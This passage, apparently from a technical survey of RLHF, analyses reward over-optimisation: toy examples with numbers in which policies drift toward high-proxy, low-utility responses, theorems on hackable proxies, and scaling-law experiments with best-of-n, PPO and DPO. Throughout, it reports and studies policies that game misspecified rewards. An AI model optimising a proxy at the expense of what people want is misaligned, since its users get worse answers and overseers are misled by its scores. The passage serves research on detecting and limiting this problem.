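where y and y′ are independent draws from the current policy. A pair that the reward ranks correctly adds to the covariance, and a pair that it ranks wrongly subtracts from it, in proportion to both the utility gap and the reward gap. A reward can therefore be accurate on held-out comparisons, which count every pair equally, and still have a negative covariance with true utility once the policy has moved.

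### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true utilities are 0, 1 and −1. The reward correctly ranks B above A, but it ranks C, the worst answer, highest.

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | Covariance |
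|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.080 | 0.061 |
| 1.2 | 68.8% | 22.8% | 8.4% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.056 | −0.249 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 2.49 | 1.46 | −0.330 | −0.445 |

At first, most of the probability that A loses goes to B, and true utility rises. It peaks near λ = 1.2 and falls back to its starting value by about λ = 1.9. As λ grows further, the policy's probability of choosing C approaches 1 and true utility approaches −1.

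Always answering B would give a true utility of 1, and no setting of λ comes close. B's share never exceeds 32%, because the optimisation that moves probability from A to B also moves it from B to C. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline but achieves only 7% of the possible improvement over the reference policy.

The policy at λ = 1.2 meets the weaker standard of success because it beats the reference, but it fails the stronger one because it does worse than a correct reward would allow at the same KL divergence. If the optimiser had used the true utilities as its reward and moved the same 0.21 nats, average utility would have been about 0.32, more than double what this policy achieves. By λ = 3 the policy has moved 2.49 nats, slightly more than it would need to answer B every time.

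Ordinary validation might not reveal the fault in this reward. If engineers sample pairs from the reference policy and discard those where both answers are the same, 89% of the remaining pairs compare A with B, which the reward ranks correctly. That 89% is higher than the accuracy reward models typically reach on held-out comparisons.

Gans gives a similar example with different proportions. A language model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their chances of being acceptable to users are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which is strongest in the rare third output. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output narrowly scores highest. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the original model, but as optimisation pressure grows without limit, average acceptability falls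 from 0.743 to 0.4.

Gans proves where this ends, but the policy improves before it gets worse. (His λ is the weight on the KL penalty, the inverse of the λ used here.) Under the exponential formula, his numbers give an average acceptability that first rises to about 0.86, near λ = 29, and doesn't fall below its starting value until λ is about 121. At the peak, the policy has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement. The good and bad outputs differ by only 0.02 in reward, so the bad one overcomes its low starting probability only under strong optimisation. How much a policy can gain before the decline depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on the reference probabilities, as well as on which response has the highest reward.

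### Few wrong rewards are safe for every optimiser

Both examples use one particular optimiser and rewards chosen to cause trouble. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe however the optimiser moves between policies. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A pair is unhackable if the proxy is constant, because nothing can raise it, if the true reward is constant, because nothing can lower it, or if both rank every policy the same way. They prove that these are the only unhackable pairs when all policies are available.

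The theorem covers sequential decision problems with finitely many states and actions. It relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a single prompt, average reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. In the three-response example, moving one percentage point of probability from B to C raises the average proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers average true utility by 0.02.

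Skalse and his co-authors show that the impossibility result still holds among policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where there is always a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for instance by treating some as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the finite-set theorem, which should require that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. A language model's response probabilities can vary continuously, so the impossibility result is more relevant to RLHF.

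However, optimising a hackable reward does not always lead to a bad outcome. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. An optimiser may not make that switch, though. If the robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, independently of the others, and optimises the attic-only proxy by exponential reweighting, it ends up always cleaning the attic and still cleaning each of the other rooms half the time. The true reward therefore rises from 1.5 to 2.

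Skalse and his co-authors acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser one in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if maximising it produces a policy worse than the reference. By this definition, the attic-only proxy is not hackable when maximised by the reweighting just described. The three-response reward is hackable, since its correlation with true utility starts at 0.58 and maximising it lowers average true utility from 0.08 to −1.

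### When what is left out competes with what is rewarded

The attic-only robot does well because cleaning the attic takes nothing from the other rooms. If it had time for only one room, the same omission would be harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a resource constraint prevents all of them from rising together without limit. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser pushes it as high as the constraint allows.

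One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the rewarded pair at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the reward keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

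The damage in this version is limited because the neglected attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can otherwise be unlimited. They assume that for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, and if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever the optimisation algorithm. They also prove that without this assumption, some incomplete proxy and some way of optimising it avoid the guaranteed loss. Diminishing returns are one natural reason for the assumption to hold, since each further gain in revenue is then worth less, while the diversity given up for it is worth as much or more.

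How far this applies to text is debatable. A response has limited length and its reader has limited attention, so reassurance can displace information. But it's less clear what it would mean for an attribute of a written answer to fall without limit. A KL penalty also stops the optimiser well short of the maximum. The recommendation example, with its peak and limited decline, is probably a better guide to RLHF than the theorem about unlimited loss.

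Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two ways to avoid the loss, and both need information that the original proxy lacks, about what to leave alone or what people care about now. Optimising the same proxy harder doesn't supply it. One way is for the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those constants, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. The other is for people to keep replacing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two leads to the best possible state.

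*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it covers every attribute people care about. In a separate one-dimensional example, the proxy is highest at the state people value least. As optimisation pressure rises, probability first shifts between states and then concentrates on that worst state.

### How often does true reward fall?

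In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often such declines occur when nobody chose the proxy to cause one. They generated many simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 and random environments with up to 512 states. In each run they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

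In roughly four out of five cases, fully optimising the proxy did not produce this decline. Neither figure is an estimate for RLHF, because blending guarantees that nearly every proxy contains some of the true reward, and a reward fitted to human comparisons may have quite different errors. Still, the experiment shows that a proxy can be wrong without causing over-optimisation.

One explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both.

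Eventually the path reaches a wall of the polytope, and the optimiser has to continue along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward. The optimiser has to turn again at each further wall, and each turn carries the same risk. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, so later steps are more likely to lower the true reward. A decline is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

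The same geometry gives a stopping rule. If the angle is known to be at most θ, the optimiser should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within that angle would start to fall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it guards against a fall in every true reward compatible with the proxy, although only one of them is real. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the true reward can still fall.

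The angle leaves out the reference policy, which matters a good deal in RLHF. In the three-response example, the proxy and the true utility are 120 degrees apart once the constant part of each is removed. This corresponds to a correlation of −0.5 when all three responses are equally likely, so optimisation starting from that uniform policy would reduce true utility immediately. Under the language model's own probabilities, the correlation is +0.58, and optimisation starting from the model raises true utility at first, because the model rarely produces C.

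### When more pressure does succeed

Optimisation may sometimes overcome a misspecified reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that compressing preferences into a score doesn't make reward hacking inevitable, because one number per response may be enough to rank the responses correctly for a particular task. The outcome depends on how the reward's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

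Some reward errors have no effect. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which has the wrong values but gives the same ranking. The constant can differ between prompts because it cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled. The arbitrary offset in every reward fitted to comparisons is therefore harmless. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is nearly as harmless, because changing λ undoes it.

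A proxy reward can be hackable in Skalse's sense even if it ranks every response correctly. For example, if three responses have true utilities of 0, 1 and 2 but proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10, a policy that gives the best response 20% of the time and the worst 80% of the time has a higher average proxy reward than one that always gives the middle response, but its average true utility is 0.4 instead of 1. Yet exponential reweighting with this reward never reduces average true utility, because every pair of responses is in the right order and so no term in the pairwise formula for the covariance is negative. Gans uses the same inequality to prove that RLHF with a perfectly accurate reward can't lower average acceptability, but the inequality holds for any reward that ranks the responses correctly.

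Best-of-n uses only the order of the responses, so it selects the same ones with this distorted reward as with the true one. Exponential reweighting also reaches the same best response eventually. But at any given KL divergence short of the maximum, reweighting by the true utility gives the highest possible average utility, so a reward with the wrong gaps does somewhat worse.

Ranking some responses wrongly may not matter under strong optimisation, provided the reward ranks the best response first. If the reference policy and the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 stay the same but the true utilities are reversed, so that B is worth −1 and C is worth 1, the reward wrongly ranks B above A but correctly ranks C first. True utility starts at −0.08, falls to −0.144 near λ = 1.2, climbs to 0.33 at λ = 3 and tends to 1, the best possible value, as λ grows. Stopping early would therefore do harm in this case.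 According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues also find that a decline followed by improvement is possible when optimising at the time of use, as are steady improvement, immediate decline, and a rise followed by a fall.

Gans shows that sufficiently strong optimisation of one objective falls short of the best possible result under another unless the two share the same best outputs. For a language model to meet this condition, the highest-scoring of all possible strings of text, including strings unlike anything a rater has seen, must also be the response people would most want. This may be realistic for short answers with a few sensible options, but it is hard to believe for free text, because models trained without a KL penalty often produce nonsense that scores highly.

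The reversed example also shows that the reward and the reference policy aren't enough to choose the right λ. They are the same in both versions, but the best λ is about 1.2 in one and as high as possible in the other. Choosing between them requires an independent measurement of true utility, even if only a small set of careful human judgements at several levels of optimisation pressure.

The other way round the argument is through the reference policy, which may carry information that the reward lacks. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and in much of it people try to be correct and make sense. For any two responses, the optimised policy satisfies

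log(π(y)/π(y′)) = log(π₀(y)/π₀(y′)) + λ (r(y) − r(y′)).

Suppose the reference policy produces the valid proof three times as often as the fabricated one. If the reward scores both proofs equally, the odds stay at 3 to 1 at every λ. The policy keeps what the language model had learned about the difference but never improves on it. If the reward instead scores the fabricated proof 1 point higher, the odds are even at about λ = 1.1, and at λ = 2 the fabricated proof is about 2.5 times as likely as the valid one. The reference policy's contribution to the log-odds is fixed, while the reward's grows in proportion to λ, so a large enough λ will reverse any language model preference that the reward contradicts.

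A strong enough reference policy can nevertheless make a bad reward very useful. Suppose C in the original example has a reference probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and A's probability increases by the difference. The rewards and utilities don't change, so C still scores highest. Average true utility now peaks at 0.97, near λ = 6.5, because the policy can move almost entirely to B before C becomes common. By λ = 11.4, C is as likely as B and average true utility is back to zero. Making C ten thousand times rarer allows early stopping to get close to the highest possible utility, but it delays the point at which C becomes as likely as B by only about 9 units of λ.

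## What happens to true quality as optimisation pressure rises?

Early stopping works only if researchers can tell where true utility peaks. Finding that peak with human judges would require new ratings at every level of optimisation pressure, so researchers usually replace the judges with a large, fixed reward model, whose score is called the gold reward. They use the gold reward to pick the better response in each comparison, train a smaller model on those comparisons to produce a proxy reward, and optimise a policy against the proxy while tracking both scores.

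### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this kind of measurement at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

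As the proxy reward went up, the average gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the gain be the rise in average gold reward. The formulas that fitted the curves were

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each method and proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the climb. The square root is a natural scale to use. At low pressure the gain is proportional to λ, by the covariance rule, while KL divergence is proportional to λ², so the gain is roughly proportional to d.

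Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). Its predictions held up when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, and they warn that it probably doesn't hold at very small distances from there.

True quality peaks where the slope of each formula is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β. The gain there is α²/4β, and it falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd, and it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

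With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n behaves as follows.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, four samples achieve more than half of the best possible gain, and 64 achieve 92% of it. Overshooting does little harm, since going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of the gain. This is because the policy's distance from the reference grows so slowly with n. A training run that keeps updating the policy has no comparable limit on how fast that distance grows.

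The peak is still well below what a correct reward would achieve. If the gold scores for a prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 1,400 responses by gold reward would gain about 3.3. On these numbers, the proxy easily meets the weaker standard of success but achieves less than two fifths of the gain required by the stronger one.

### What moves the peak

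Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across all sizes and let only β fall, so a larger reward model barely changed the early climb but delayed the decline. Small changes in β have a large effect. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

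More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

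The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and were surprised that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy any faster. It started from a higher gold score and so gained less from optimisation, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by present standards. The paper cautions that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these patterns.

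Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same rise in proxy reward. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation pressure across methods. When gold score was plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

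Gao and colleagues found that varying the weight of the KL penalty, a standard part of the RLHF objective, did not change the gold reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. A penalised run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but stopped at a smaller divergence, so the penalty acted as early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at each divergence, so optimising the proxy more efficiently did not improve true quality in that experiment. The researchers suspected that the result was sensitive to their training settings, and PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one.

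Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to distribution shift. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not cause this decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both terms normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of each rise in the proxy. That fraction is the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of each proxy gain is expected to be a gain in gold reward, however hard the proxy is optimised. Errors with heavy tails behave differently.

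Fresh comparisons should therefore delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gain. Three rounds add about 1.1βd, and nine add twice that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation with a gold reward and found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, while the improvements began to level off after three. That fits a logarithm, but also other curves. The extra gain also depends on new labels, so it doesn't come from optimisation pressure alone.

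### The same curve without a reward model

DPO and related methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

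Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and deteriorated almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so the rise and fall wasn't universal even within this one study.

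Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they are not enough to choose between these two formulas.

How accurately a DPO or SLiC policy's implicit reward predicted preferences had little or no relation to its win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline either, although these methods do tend to reward long answers. A more basic problem than any single bad feature is that the comparisons leave the policy badly underdetermined. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third.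 The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the first two, so any policy that makes them equally likely minimises it, even if both probabilities are tiny and the third response gets nearly all the rest. With real text, almost every possible response is unjudged, like the third.

### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

Gao and his co-authors found that more data helped but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the best achievable gain grows like

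√(min(log M, K)).

Whichever is smaller, the budget or the amount of data, sets the limit, so increasing the other helps little.

The formula comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. The optimised policy sees the labels on M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and picks a relevant response. Its expected gain can't exceed

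s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves. The first concerns the budget. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much a change of K nats can raise the average of any quantity. For normally distributed rewards it gives

gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2

for every positive number t. The tightest choice is t = √(2K)/s, which yields s√(2K). This limit applies even to a policy that knows the gold reward perfectly.

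The second half concerns the data, in which M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them suited to the prompt at hand. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM random draws, which, if the draws are normal, lies on average at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. This limit holds for any reward model and any training algorithm.

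Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that nearly reaches this limit. It takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and ranks them all. It then draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. This selection uses at most K nats. The gain again grows like a square root, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking the responses by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough of them.

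If one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the data cap the gain at 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and at 4.2 with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons therefore less than doubles the cap.

By the same arithmetic, the useful optimisation budget is about log(2pM), which for those two datasets is 2.5 and 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most another 2.3 nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. Under the more cautious bound that the construction attains, they justify half as many extra nats, or about three times as many samples. A team that increases its budget in nats in proportion to its data will therefore optimise far too hard.

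In the model, optimising the proxy too hard brings no further gain but never lowers the average gold reward, because the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels. The bound levels off without falling. Any actual decline has to come from the errors of a fitted network, which this theory leaves out.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward from Nvidia's Nemotron family and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They repeated this by exponentially reweighting the same responses, which approximates the exact RLHF solution without training a policy.

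Under best-of-n, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √M explained only 80% and one in M only 57%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference from the square-root fit could easily be chance. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy. The tests clearly favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Log M only roughly doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape.

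The effect of M is also hard to interpret because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

A bigger gap between the theory and the experiment is that the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and every response in the test was a new answer to a new prompt. Taken literally, the theory would predict hardly any gain on these responses. If the quality of an answer depended on a few features that the network already computes, a modest number of comparisons could identify the best of a great many unseen responses, and the ceiling wouldn't apply.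 The formula is best treated as a good empirical description with a suggestive derivation. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences for future work.

### Rise and fall is only one possible shape

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats the rise and fall in these curves as one of the four possible shapes listed earlier. It calls the reverse, a fall followed by a recovery, "reward grokking". The curves are all averages over many prompts, and they can give the impression that every imperfect reward follows the same arc.

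In best-of-n sampling, the effect of raising n depends on the average true reward of the reference policy's responses at each percentile of proxy reward. A larger n shifts selection towards the higher percentiles. If average true reward rises over the lower percentiles and falls over the higher ones, raising n helps at first and later does harm. If it falls and then rises, raising n does harm before it helps. More samples always help if average true reward rises across all percentiles, and never help if it falls across all of them.

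Khalaf and colleagues state that nothing else can happen for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and zero for all the rest. The average under best-of-n is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Average true reward starts at 0.40, reaches 0.61 at n = 3, drops to about 0.05 near n = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 by n = 1,000. The published proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The list of four is complete if true reward has at most one peak or trough as the proxy percentile rises. Without that condition, average true reward could still recover after a measured decline, or fall again after a measured recovery.

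On a single prompt, gold reward can fall and then recover as optimisation increases. Gao et al. give an example in which a 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among one policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The smooth hump in gold reward appears only after averaging over many such prompts.

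Errors confined to the very top of the proxy's range can be enough to cause a decline. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule with the right setting beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50. At n = 50, the response best-of-n picks falls in the faulty region 92% of the time. Only 5% of responses sampled at random from the reference policy would fall there, so this proxy would look excellent in ordinary validation.

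The gentler rule is soft best-of-n. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of λ times the proxy reward, so a higher λ favours high-scoring responses more strongly. An accompanying algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best n or λ, but it needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. A second experiment used trained proxies of 44 million parameters and a gold reward fitted to human preferences. In the runs where the gold reward peaked and then declined, HedgeTune found the peak and avoided the decline.

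### What a gold reward cannot test

A gold reward gives every response a single number, so labels that always favour the higher number cannot form a cycle, and all simulated raters have the same preferences. Any noise in the labels is usually random, whereas human mistakes are often systematic. The experimental design therefore excludes most of the failures that make a reward misspecified in form, including cyclic preferences, lasting disagreement between groups of raters, and evaluators who see only part of what happened.

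Experiments that train a small proxy to imitate a large gold reward model do include one kind of misspecification. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the true human reward generally lies outside the set of functions a reward model can represent, and that this setup is meant to simulate that. A 3-million-parameter proxy may well be unable to reproduce a 6-billion-parameter gold reward, however much data it is trained on. But Gao's comparison of proxy sizes can't isolate this limit, because the data was fixed at 90,000 comparisons and larger models also learned faster from the same data. Part of their advantage is therefore lower estimation error.

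The curves therefore mostly reflect estimation error, limited capacity and distribution shift. These faults are easier to fix, which is consistent with the finding that larger proxies, more labels and fresh rounds of comparison all help. There is no reason to expect the same improvement when a reward fails because raters disagree, since more labels would only make it match their average more precisely.

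Gao and colleagues describe a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Their experiments leave it out, which they call the main limitation of their work. The riddle is a small example of this mismatch. The gold reward scores the pothole higher than the sponge, the conventional answer, so by the experiment's own measure the policy ended up with the better answer.

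Some recent work uses pairwise comparisons instead of a single gold score, but still reduces quality to one number. Rafailov and his co-authors had GPT-4 compare each policy's outputs with the same summaries in the dataset, so each policy's quality is a single win rate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation relied on synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and can't supply a running score during training. Its more realistic test uses GPT-4o to compare the outputs of different models and converts the win rates into Elo ratings. Elo gives each model one number and predicts wins from the difference, so the ratings can't show a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

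Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, define the ground truth as a probability for every pair of responses, which allows preferences to be cyclic. They train two language models to find comparisons on which a group of preference models disagree, as candidates for extra human labels. In small experiments with a synthetic oracle instead of people, the trained models found more cases where the group's average prediction reversed the oracle's clear preference. These experiments measure how often an evaluator is wrong when models search for its mistakes, not how quality changes as a policy optimises against it. The search can also miss errors that all the preference models share, which a common misspecification would produce.

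Cyclic preferences make it difficult even to draw the curve of true quality, because its shape depends on what the policy is compared with. Take the brief, thorough and funny answers A, B and C from earlier, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that switches from A to C, then to B, then back to A wins two thirds of the comparisons with its previous version at every step, which looks like steady progress, but it finishes where it began. If the policy is compared with A throughout, its win rate goes from 50% to 67%, then to 33%, and back to 50%.

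## When does better optimisation help although the reward is wrong?

Gold reward rises before it falls, and engineers usually stop training while it is still rising. How fast a reward improves the policy therefore matters as much as the policy it would eventually produce. A wrong reward sometimes improves the policy faster than a correct one, which is the strongest argument so far for optimising a misspecified reward.

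### Which errors affect training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy gradient training. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, make a sampled response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below.

Their policy gives each response a number called a logit, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the simplest version, where responses have no features in common, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

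π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average proxy reward. A response therefore gains ground if it scores above average, and gains it faster if the policy already produces it often.

An error in a response's reward usually matters little if the response still scores below the policy's initial average. In this model, the average reward V never falls during training, so the response stays below average and its logit keeps dropping. For example, it hardly matters whether a nonsensical answer scores −1 or −0.5. The best response is an exception, because scoring it below average steers training away from it.

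Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, since π(y) multiplies the rate. But this protection weakens as training continues, because the proof requires the response's initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the error is 2 points, the features have length 1, and the resulting policies may differ by at most one percentage point. The threshold is then about 1 in 2.2 million after one unit of training time and 1 in 49 billion after two. These thresholds are very conservative, but the trend matches the earlier example, in which a one-in-a-million answer did no harm until λ was large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern for optimally aligned policies, where the impact of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty falls.

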